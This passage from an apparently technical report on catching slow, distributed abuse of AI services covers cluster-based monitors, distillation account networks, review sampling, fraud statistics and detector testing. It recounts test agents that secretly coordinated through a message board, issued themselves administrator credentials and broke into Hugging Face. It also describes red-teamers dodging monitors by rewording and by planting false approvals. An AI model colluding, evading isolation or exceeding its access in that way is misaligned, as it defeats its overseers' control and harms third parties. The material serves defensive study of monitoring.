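| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

At a looser setting with 100 times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor reached 85 percent recall with a false positive rate of 4.30 percent. At the same recall, the standard monitor's false positive rate was 9.01 percent. The stateful monitor also reacted sooner, with a 99th-percentile delay of 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor with 68.3 percent recall.

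In these figures, a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses a single harmful request. An attacker who rewords that request might still complete the campaign, unless the company uses the refusal to investigate the whole cluster.

Harmful activity is also a much smaller share of real traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, about 1 percent are harmful, whereas in the customer-records example only one record opening in 40,000 was part of the theft. At a false positive rate of 1.47 percent, a service with 10 million harmless conversations a day would refuse 147,000 of them.

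Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this. The gap is 6 to 12 points at 10 to 1 and about 11 points at 100 to 1, though those comparisons use different false positive rates. A likely reason for the narrowing is that harmless requests with mistakenly high scores begin to fill the clusters.

The monitor also depends on the first score, so it would miss ten agents that each copy one record a day with their usual tool. The company needs the combined counts to detect that theft.

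### The two-month adversarial test

Six testers spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could inspect its scores and cluster assignments and start again whenever they liked. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identifiers.

Their attacks exposed two weaknesses. First, changes in names and vocabulary could scatter one campaign over several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Brown and colleagues responded by matching each request with a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Second, ambiguous items stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused many false alarms, which hurt honest users. The final version removes duplicates, ranks the stored items by suspicion and gives the second model only the top few.

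The monitor also caught ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The testers tried many variants of the same trick, and these fell into the same clusters even when the testers changed accounts. In another kind of attack, they planted false approvals in the text to mislead the second model. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82 percent.

The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions. Within one conversation, the rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens. This suggests an attacker's trial and error makes detection easier. A patient abuser who already has a working method would leave fewer variants to find.

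### Networks that copied models

Most evidence from practice comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies often legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic reports that several Chinese AI companies used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities on a large scale.

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account per day |
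|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 | About 860 at the peak |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 | About 6 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Unknown |
| Zhipu | 273 | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | About 1,100 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |

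These averages are calculated from Anthropic's figures and may hide large differences between accounts, but an ordinary user might easily send 6 or 13 requests a day. The Moonshot and Xiaomi networks are therefore the closest published match to low-rate abuse by many accounts, although each campaign was enormous. A network set up to collect only 1,200 customer records would leave much less evidence.

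To find these networks, Anthropic looks for irregular activity and for metadata that ties accounts to the same proxy service. It then tries to attribute the activity to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. This is needed because an organisation can switch accounts, as Alibaba did when Anthropic banned its first pool and it quickly moved its traffic to the second.

The content of the requests also linked the accounts. Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and a residential proxy doesn't disguise repeated text. Shared infrastructure is weaker evidence of a common purpose, because the same proxy services sell access to many customers. Some of Alibaba's accounts therefore also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

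Anthropic states its attributions with high confidence but does not report a false positive rate or how long detection took, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

### Grouping conversations without reading them all

Anthropic had a way to find coordinated accounts before these campaigns. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups millions of conversations to show how people use Claude. The system also revealed accounts that were working together to generate spam.

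*CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes Clio's four stages. One model extracts the main features of each conversation and leaves out personal details. An embedding model helps group similar conversations, and a third model summarises each group. The last model checks the summaries for private information and grades them from 1 to 5. Clio also drops small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, because a summary of a few people's conversations could reveal who they are.

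Clio analyzes past conversations. It suits periodic searches for misuse that nobody has thought to look for, for example after a new model is released or before an election. Tamkin and colleagues also used it to improve Anthropic's existing safety systems. Brown and colleagues consider repeatedly regrouping conversations in this way too slow and expensive for live traffic, so their monitor updates its clusters one request at a time.

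The privacy rules limit what Clio can find. If ten accounts each hold one relevant conversation a month, they produce 40 in four months, and a minimum of 50 conversations would remove the whole group. Lowering the minimum would reveal more slow campaigns but also expose more innocent people. The rules don't guarantee privacy either. *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack that extracts private information from Clio's results.

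### Innocent people in a suspicious group

One objection to pooling activity is that one person's requests can affect how a company treats another. But Brown and colleagues' results suggest that pooling puts fewer innocent people under suspicion, not more. At the same recall of 85 percent, their monitor stopped fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the standard one.

The mistakes may affect different people, however. If 30 students did the same computer security exercise on a university network, their sessions would have similar wording and the same target, network address and deadline. A monitor that treats similarity between sessions as strong evidence could mistake the class for a campaign. Brown and colleagues warn the second model in its instructions that the policy can block legitimate defensive work and cause harm through false positives. Their harmless traffic consisted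 mainly of ordinary coding and web tasks, so the error rate for students and security professionals could be much higher.

Some people don't know they are part of a network. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, so the fraudulent accounts contained the work of people who thought they were using another model. Xiaomi's requests included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of its users. Anyone who investigates such accounts will read innocent people's conversations.

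A company can reduce the harm by using a cluster only to choose which accounts to examine, and by requiring separate evidence before it bans any of them. This won't catch everyone, because in a well-divided campaign most accounts have done nothing wrong by themselves. For those accounts, an intermediate step such as identity verification makes more sense than a ban. Anthropic can require verification when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans users who fail. Verification is less of a burden on an honest user than losing the account, but it gives the company still more personal data.

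### Campaigns spread over several providers

A company can cluster only the conversations it receives, so it may see just part of an operation that uses several providers. Anthropic investigated a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps with false profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the personas' messages, while models from other providers suggested replies for paid human workers and produced the profile pictures. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. Anthropic shared its findings with the other providers.

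Zhipu also divided its work between two companies' models, copying answers to security exercises from another American company's model and using Claude to grade them. In Brown and colleagues' test, the model that held the whole plan was one that anyone can download and run privately, so in a real campaign the plan might never reach any provider.

The main channel for sharing evidence is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists what they may share: weaknesses in models, threats such as suspected attackers and their methods, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, which includes profiling attackers and detecting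 misuse. The Forum's *Progress Update* confirms that members have exchanged material in all three categories and describes plans for a trial with other AI companies.

AI companies share less information about coordinated accounts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Forum to detect distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites later testimony from the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. They feared breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. SpaceXAI and all smaller AI companies are not members of the Forum.

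The article lists four kinds of evidence that would be useful for companies to share: account indicators, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts. Hashes match only when the text is identical, so companies could match Alibaba's fixed prompt if they hashed that part separately, but they would miss reworded requests.

In July 2026, senators from both parties introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to remove the legal doubt. It would exempt good-faith exchanges about certain AI security risks from antitrust law, but companies would have to limit other uses of the information and prove their purpose if sued. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its authors advised the sponsors. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law already allows more joint safety work than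 the debate suggests.

In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach an AI antitrust exemption to defence legislation. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described another bipartisan proposal, under which NIST would help companies counter foreign distillation.

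Government channels mostly serve other purposes. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group that shares information about software flaws found by AI, not evidence about users. A planned federal centre for sharing information about AI threats would be closer to what providers need, but it was still in development in February, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

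Even the July bill would probably not cover a criminal who used three providers to steal a shop's customer records a few at a time. It covers copying by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security, along with risks such as weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI.

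## Scheduled review and investigation by people

Counts, inventories and clusters raise an alarm only when a score passes a preset limit. Abuse that barely changes those scores can continue for years. In a scheduled review, people examine a fixed number of agents or accounts every month, whether or not an alarm has gone off.

### What reviewers should look at

The simplest review takes a random sample of actions. If a share *p* of all actions is harmful, a sample of *n* actions contains at least one harmful action with this probability:

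1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer needs a random sample of about 3,000 actions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful action. At 30 seconds per action, the review takes 25 hours. In the customer-records example, one record opening in 40,000 is part of the theft, so the reviewer would need to check about 120,000 openings, which would take 1,000 hours. Even then, the reviewer would probably dismiss the opening of a stolen record as the result of a mistyped customer number.

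Reviewing one agent's work over a month makes more sense. An agent performs about 15,000 actions in that time, too many to read, so the reviewer needs a summary. It should include how many records the agent opened compared with similar agents, how many belonged to customers it wasn't serving, which services it contacted for the first time, and who changed its instructions. An agent that isn't being abused opens about 120 records a month by mistake, while the copying agent's summary would list about 420. The reviewer can pick ten of the 420 and check whether any support request explains them.

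### Choosing which agents to review

Suppose reviewers have time for 20 of the 2,000 agents each month. If they review the agents in turn, a full round takes 100 months, or more than eight years. If they choose at random each month, 37 percent of agents will still be unreviewed after 100 months, while others will have been reviewed several times.

Reviewers can also rank agents by risk, for example by how far each agent's total record openings exceed its baseline. The copying agent has a 66 percent chance of being among the top 20 after 30 days and a 94 percent chance after 60 days.

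| How reviewers choose 20 agents a month | Chance of reviewing the copying agent within 120 days | Same chance if the theft doesn't affect the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| In turn | 4% | 4% |
| At random | 4% | 4% |
| By risk | Over 99% | 4% at most |

The last column matters because a thief can influence the score. If the agent serves fewer genuine customers each day and uses the spare time to copy records, its total stays at 200. If the total falls slightly below 200, the agent will almost never reach the top 20. Reviewing agents in turn has a different weakness, because anyone who knows the order can start stealing the day after a review.

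Reviewers should therefore still choose some agents at random. If they choose 14 agents by risk and 6 at random, the chance of reviewing the copying agent after the first month falls only from 66 to 61 percent.

Random reviews also let the company estimate how much abuse the alarms miss. If six random reviews a month find nothing for a year, the company can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 4 percent of its agents, or roughly 80, are doing something its reviewers would recognise as abuse. That assurance is weak, but a year without findings from reviews chosen by risk ranking would provide none about agents with low scores.

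### How fraud comes to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly collects cases of fraud by employees, managers and owners. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that fraud examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The schemes had a median duration of 12 months and a median loss of $104,000. The third that ended within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with about $1.1 million for the 5 percent that lasted more than five years.

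| What uncovered the fraud | Share of cases | Median length of the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |

Audits and management reviews together uncovered about nine times as many frauds as automated monitoring, even though nearly half of the victims had some form of proactive data monitoring. But the frauds that automated monitoring uncovered had usually run for less time. Frauds uncovered through a notification from the police had run the longest, with a median of 24 months.

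Agents may be easier to monitor automatically than employees because they leave a record of almost everything they do, but they are less likely to prompt a tip. More than half of the tips in the study came from employees and about a fifth from customers, and an agent has no colleague working beside it who might notice something odd.

Customers could fill part of this gap if the company let them see when an agent had opened their record. If one customer in 200 complained about an unexplained opening, the theft would produce its first complaint after about 20 days. Innocent mistakes across the fleet would also produce about 40 complaints a day, so the company would have to count complaints for each agent instead of treating every complaint as a sign of theft.

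Unannounced checks seem to help. ACFE found that fraud lasted a median of 8 months at organisations with surprise audits and 16 months at those without. At organisations with job rotation or mandatory holidays, the median was 8 months instead of 12, and the median loss was $65,000 instead of $128,000. Only 27 percent of victims had such a policy. These differences don't prove that the policies work, because an organisation that makes people take holidays probably has other good controls too. The study also leaves out undiscovered fraud.

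### Leave and rotation for agents

Mandatory leave helps expose fraud because many schemes need constant attention. A bookkeeper who hides missing payments has to keep adjusting the accounts, and a replacement may notice when the adjustments stop. ACFE lists refusal to take vacations as a warning sign, and the median loss in cases where it appeared was $250,000. A company can interrupt an agent's work in similar ways.

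| Practice for employees | Equivalent for agents | Abuse it may interrupt | Abuse that may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory leave | Replace credentials and clear memory | Use of a stolen key, planted instructions | Theft by someone who can obtain the new key |
| Job rotation | Give the work to a second agent | Abuse tied to one agent | A fault in a model that both agents share |
| Separation of duties | Let a different system approve or send the work | Abuse by one agent alone | Abuse by agents that cooperate |

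If the company replaces every key every 30 days, a thief who steals one at a random time can use it for 15 days on average. At ten records a day, the thief would take an average of about 150 records instead of 1,200.

Rotation also helps investigators find the cause. Suppose the copying agent swaps its queue of customers with another agent. If the unexplained openings stay with the queue, the cause is probably the customers or their requests. If they move with the agent, investigators should examine its memory and configuration. They can then assign the agent to a different user to find out whether its current user is responsible. They should make one change at a time, and save a copy of the agent's memory before clearing it, because it may contain the only evidence of a planted instruction.

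An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows the limits of these measures. During tests of their hacking skills, agents that were supposed to work alone had been leaving one another messages on Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. On 5 and 6 July, staff removed the shared credential from new jobs and rebuilt the server, which erased the messages. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the server's cache and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials.

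A company has to clear shared storage as well as each agent's own memory, and replace any key that can create other keys. Separation of duties assumes that the separated parties don't cooperate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated test environments) that used an unauthorised message board.

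### The burden of alarms

Reviewers also have to check the flags that monitors raise every day. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 80 of those, but its false positive rate is 1.5 percent, close to the rate Brown and colleagues measured, so it also flags about 15,000 harmless conversations. Only about one flag in 190 is correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take 157 people working eight hours a day.

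Staged checks can reduce the number of conversations people have to review. In this example, a stronger model reads each flagged conversation in full and keeps 90 percent of the harmful ones and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Another check then compares each remaining conversation with the account's history and keeps 90 percent of the harmful ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones.

| After this check | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is harmful |
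|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| First monitor | 80 | 15,000 | 0.5% |
| Stronger model | 72 | 750 | 9% |
| Account history | 65 | 75 | 46% |

The company now has 140 cases a day, few enough for nine people to spend half an hour on each. However, the service catches 65 harmful conversations instead of 80. Real checks would probably perform worse than these because they tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both models could flag a computer security student's homework.

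To detect slow abuse, the company should keep the flags that later checks reject. With the daily limit of 220 records, for example, the copying agent causes about twice as many alarms as an innocent one, but reviewers can notice this only if the software keeps closed alarms and groups them by agent.

People should also check a random sample of the flags that the stronger model rejects. It rejects about 14,250 a day, of which 8 are harmful, so a reviewer who checks 50 a day would find a harmful one about every 36 days. That is slow, but without these checks the company wouldn't learn what the stronger model was missing.

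### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, the OpenAI agents with the message board also broke into Hugging Face. Some exercises in their test, ExploitGym, may have been impossible to solve, and the agents concluded that Hugging Face might have the answers. The attack was fast, but both companies published detailed accounts of it, so it is a useful example of how an investigation works.

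Hugging Face uses language models to separate real signals from noise in its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that correlating several signals revealed the break-in. The agents entered the company's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend slowed the response, though the disclosure doesn't confirm it.

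The next step is to stop the damage without destroying the evidence. Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. While stopping the intrusion, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had used as a base. If they had only cut the connection, they might have lost the most detailed record of the attack.

Investigators then turn the records into a timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary of this work. The staff recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into roughly 6,280 clusters. They matched the agents' logs with Hugging Face's platform logs, which gave them two separately kept records of much of the attack. An AI model helped them decode most of the commands the agents had split up and encrypted.

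The recovered actions cover about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). The pace was uneven, with 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*). Most of the actions failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), so investigators also had to work out which ones had caused harm.

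A person who spent one minute on each action in the log would need about 37 working days to read it all. Hugging Face had AI agents analyse the log and estimates that this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because the log was full of attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Other companies could avoid this delay by choosing and testing such a model before they need it.

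Investigators can use a timeline to work out what the intruder reached. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and read some operational data about searches. OpenAI adds that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) also reported that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

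### How long it took to connect the records

Hugging Face still didn't know who was behind the attack when it published its disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI had the missing records but didn't connect them with the breach until 20 July.

| Date | Event | Days until the connection |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and unauthorised internet access | 55 |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue | 23 |
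| 5 July | After an outage, responders find an unauthorised user on the package server and begin to rebuild it | 15 |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 4 |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents | 1 |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach had affected its data there. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two because of the attack. According to an OpenAI conference talk recounted by Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, that was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's server name and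 the same outside account also appeared in Hugging Face's records.

The break-in took days, but the warning signs had accumulated for almost two months. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the people leading the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Different people had handled each sign as a separate problem. A monthly review of all activity on the package server could have put the May observation next to the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, though this is much easier to see in hindsight.

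OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitoring, so the calculation is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would catch a different incident.

Working out why the agents behaved this way took longer than reconstructing what they did. OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and tests. It found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from this group. The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, had less time and worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR, the evaluation group that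 employs two of them, expects a full investigation of such an incident to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### AI investigators and slow schemes

Hugging Face's AI agents worked from a log that consisted almost entirely of the attacker's actions, an advantage that most investigators of slow abuse lack. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder task of finding an attack among ordinary activity.

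They simulated two companies, one with about 600,000 logged events and the other with more than 2 million, and inserted attacks based on 74 scenarios written by a security expert. The simulation also produced innocent events that looked suspicious, such as logins during business trips. Each AI investigator received a short alert, searched the logs with up to 20 model calls and wrote a report. Amouyal and colleagues tested five ways of organising the work, all with GPT-5.5, and used four scores:

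- Event recall is the share of the attack's events that the investigator came across during its search.
- Findings recall is the share of expected conclusions that its report contains.
- Indicator recall is the share of the attack's indicators, such as network addresses and email addresses, that the report lists.
- Indicator precision is the share of listed indicators that really belong to the attack.

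For example, if an attack used four addresses and the report lists three of them plus two innocent ones, indicator recall is 75 percent and indicator precision is 60 percent. The ranges in the table cover the two companies.

| Length of attack | Scenarios | Event recall | Findings recall | Indicator recall | Indicator precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 4 | 95–97% | 100% | 76–80% | 56–59% |
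| Hours | 44 | 97% | 96–97% | 86% | 70–72% |
| Several days | 26 | 82–86% | 86–91% | 89–92% | 60–68% |

The averages for the longest attacks are better than Amouyal and colleagues expected, but they include much weaker results on slow schemes and thefts by insiders.

| Scheme | Event recall | Findings recall |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting invoice payments through ordinary-looking emails over weeks | 37–76% | 38–75% |
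| Slow data theft through an app that a user was tricked into authorising | 44% | 61% |
| Mass download by an employee who is about to resign | 50–66% | 52–72% |
| Theft of source code with valid access | 56–83% | 57–83% |

In the slow schemes, the investigators noticed the first suspicious event but failed to follow what happened later in other systems. In the insider cases, every action used valid credentials, so the evidence lay in unusual amounts, times or choices of files. The investigators didn't reliably make the statistical comparisons needed to find it. Detecting the customer-records theft requires both following later events across systems and making these comparisons.

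A company can make the task easier by doing the statistics first. It can give the model the result of the cumulative sum test, the list of unexplained records and the date the count began to rise, instead of asking it to search the logs for anything unusual. Nobody has tested this on LEGION, but giving the investigators more ready-made tools improved event recall slightly.

The benchmark used simulated companies, its comparison with human investigators is unfinished, and newer models than GPT-5.5 are now available. Every investigation also began with an alert, which slow abuse may never trigger. Even so, roughly three to four in ten of the indicators in these reports belonged to innocent activity, so a person should check each one before the company blocks an address or questions its owner.

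### Graded responses

The response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how fast the harm is growing. OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts about its own models. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes sense for an attack that can spread through a network in hours. At ten records a day, the copying agent takes less than one record in 30 minutes, so the company can take a day or two to gather evidence.

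| Evidence | Response | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| A count has drifted upwards | Save the logs and compare the agent with its peers | None |
| The drift continues and no change in the work explains it | A person reviews the agent's records | Some loss of privacy |
| Many records have no matching support request | Replace the credential and require approval for such records | Slower work |
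| A separate source, such as the database log or customer complaints, supports the suspicion | Pause the agent and question the user | Interrupted work, stress |
| Investigators have established who was responsible and that they intended it | Close the account, discipline the user or go to the police | Severe if the finding is wrong |

Early responses have to be mild because most alarms are false. At the looser setting, the cumulative sum test raises 2.7 false alarms a day across the fleet, or about 1,000 a year, to catch one dishonest user. If the company questioned an employee after every alarm, it would question almost 80 innocent people, on average, before reaching the thief. On the service with a million conversations, closing an account for each of the 140 daily cases would punish about 27,000 honest users a year.

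Even strong evidence against an agent may not implicate its user, because an outsider or the model itself may be responsible. Investigators should therefore ask the user a neutral question, such as "Did you ask for these records?", but secure the logs first in case the user is guilty.

Users also need a way to appeal the decision, preferably to someone who took no part in it. If the company clears a user, it should also correct the alarm in that user's history. Otherwise the false alarm will raise their risk score, and they may be among the 20 agents and users that reviewers examine the following month.

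## Testing whether slow abuse would be caught

A company can't count the slow campaigns it has missed. To estimate the number, it has to run harmless imitations of such campaigns, with known start dates and amounts, and check which ones its staff find.

### What to measure

Many detection studies report how often a detector classifies single messages or actions correctly, but this is a poor guide to how well it catches slow abuse. Suppose a test log contains a million actions, of which 1,000 are harmful and belong to ten campaigns of 100 actions each.

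| Detector | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Actions classified correctly | Campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | 99.90% | 0 of 10 |
| Adds up each agent's actions | 50 (5 per campaign) | 400 | 99.87% | 10 of 10 |

When abuse is rare, a detector that flags nothing can have higher accuracy than one that catches some of the abuse. Recall per action, the share of harmful actions caught, can also mislead. If one noisy campaign contains 9,000 harmful actions and nine slow campaigns contain 100 each, a detector that catches all of the noisy campaign and none of the slow ones has a recall of 91 percent per action but 10 percent per campaign.

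Even recall per campaign includes some campaigns caught by chance. At the looser setting of the cumulative sum test, an innocent agent causes a false alarm about once in 738 days, so about 15 percent of innocent agents cause one within any 120 days. If the theft had no effect on the detector, the detector would still raise an alarm during about 15 percent of 120-day campaigns. The company should compare its recall with this figure, and count a campaign as caught only if the alarm leads a reviewer to the planted actions.

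Average time to detection is misleading if it leaves out missed campaigns. Suppose one detector catches three of ten campaigns on day 10 and misses the rest. Another catches the same three on day 10 and the other seven on day 90. The first averages 10 days and the second 66, although the second is better. The share of all campaigns caught by day 30, 60, 90 and 120 is a safer measure.

The company should measure harm up to the day someone stops the campaign. If the alarm comes on day 29, a reviewer opens it on day 41 and the company replaces the credential on day 43, the thief has taken 430 records, up from 290 on the day of the alarm.

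False alarms are easiest to interpret per entity per month. The 2.7 false alarms a day in the example fleet amount to 0.04 per agent per month, or one every two years. A rate per action doesn't show how unevenly false alarms are distributed. If a detector wrongly flags one action in 10,000, an agent with 15,000 actions a month has 1.5 false alarms a month, while a user with 150 actions a month has one every five or six years.

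### Planting stand-in campaigns

In the customer-records example, the company could add a few thousand invented customers to its database. A script could then open their records under the credentials of randomly chosen agents, at several rates and over several periods. These reads expose nobody's data, but they have to look genuine in the log, with ordinary customer numbers, session identifiers and creation dates. If all the invented customers joined on the same day, reviewers would soon recognise them.

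One person outside the review team keeps the list of stand-ins, and the reviewers treat every case as real. That person steps in before anyone questions an innocent employee or closes an account. Afterwards, the company removes the planted reads from its baselines.

The company can test more cheaply with old logs. It copies six months of records, adds the extra reads that simulate abuse, and runs its detectors over the copy as if the events were live. It can repeat this thousands of times with different agents and start dates. Some apparent false alarms may be real abuse that nobody noticed at the time, so someone should review the strongest ones.

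The next step is to plot the share of campaigns caught against the number of records taken per day, with a separate line for each campaign length. The table gives the values the company should expect if it checks each agent's total once, at the end of the campaign, with the limit at 3.89 standard deviations. These values are based on the same assumptions as the earlier calculations.

| Extra records a day | 30-day campaign | 60-day campaign | 120-day campaign |
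|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 10 | 12% | 49% | 94% |
| 20 | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The chance of detection rises steeply with the number of records taken per day. Over 120 days, it is 12 percent at five records a day and 94 percent at ten. A company that tested only thefts of 20 records a day lasting two months or more would catch almost all of them, but it would not learn how often it misses a thief who takes five. The most useful single result is the rate at which the company catches half the campaigns, about seven records a day over 120 days.

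If the measured results are worse than the calculated ones, the company should check at which stage it missed the campaigns. Suppose it plants 30 campaigns, its logs fully record 29, its detectors flag 24, and its reviewers escalate 15. It misses the most at review, and lowering the alarm threshold would give the reviewers even more to read.

Replaying logs can't show that a monitor is missing from part of the live system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap affected the blocking of single dangerous requests rather than slow abuse, but a planted request in that channel could have exposed the gap within a day. The company therefore also needs some live stand-ins for abusers, even though testing a 120-day campaign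 this way takes 120 days.

### How much a clean result proves

Live tests are slow, so the company will probably have few of them. If the true miss rate is *m* and the campaigns are independent, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95 percent confidence is:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a detector catches all 30 campaigns in a test, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 9.5 percent, so it could still miss almost one campaign in ten. When a test has no misses, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of campaigns.

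| Campaigns planted | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses | Highest plausible miss rate after one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

These limits get much weaker when the company divides its results by rate and length. If it spreads 30 campaigns evenly over six combinations, each combination gets only five, and catching all five is still consistent with a miss rate as high as 45 percent. The company would do better to use thousands of replays to draw the curves, and the live campaigns to check that logging, alarms and reviewers work together.

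The formula also applies only to campaigns like the ones in the test. In CSTM-Bench, the single-session reader caught all 26 original attacks, which by the formula would put its miss rate below 11 percent, but it missed 12 of them after they were reworded. Testing more of the original attacks would have made the estimate more precise but would not have revealed this weakness.

### Where published tests fall short

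Most published tests imitate slowness by placing harmful sessions among harmless ones. This is a fair test of dilution, and of methods that ignore dates, such as Magnet's inventory. But it doesn't test the effects of model updates, seasonal changes, new staff and the deletion of old logs over real months, or whether an inventory or short list drops its early evidence. The CERT data cover 18 months, but the employees are simulated. UNICORN's longest attack exercise lasted two weeks.

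Harmful cases are also far too common. The share of alarms that are correct depends on the share *π* of users who are abusive:

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Here *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate. Magnet's test had about as many attacks as harmless cases and gave a precision of 95.5 percent. If only one user in 2,000 were abusive, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 1 percent. Readers should therefore take recall and the false positive rate from the study and calculate precision for their own service.

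Attackers in these tests seldom adapt to the detector. Brown and colleagues' two months of adversarial testing are an exception, and Azarafrooz allowed one round of rewording. How the attacks are prepared can matter more than which monitor is used. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5 percent to more than 20 percent, depending on how they prepared the attacks.

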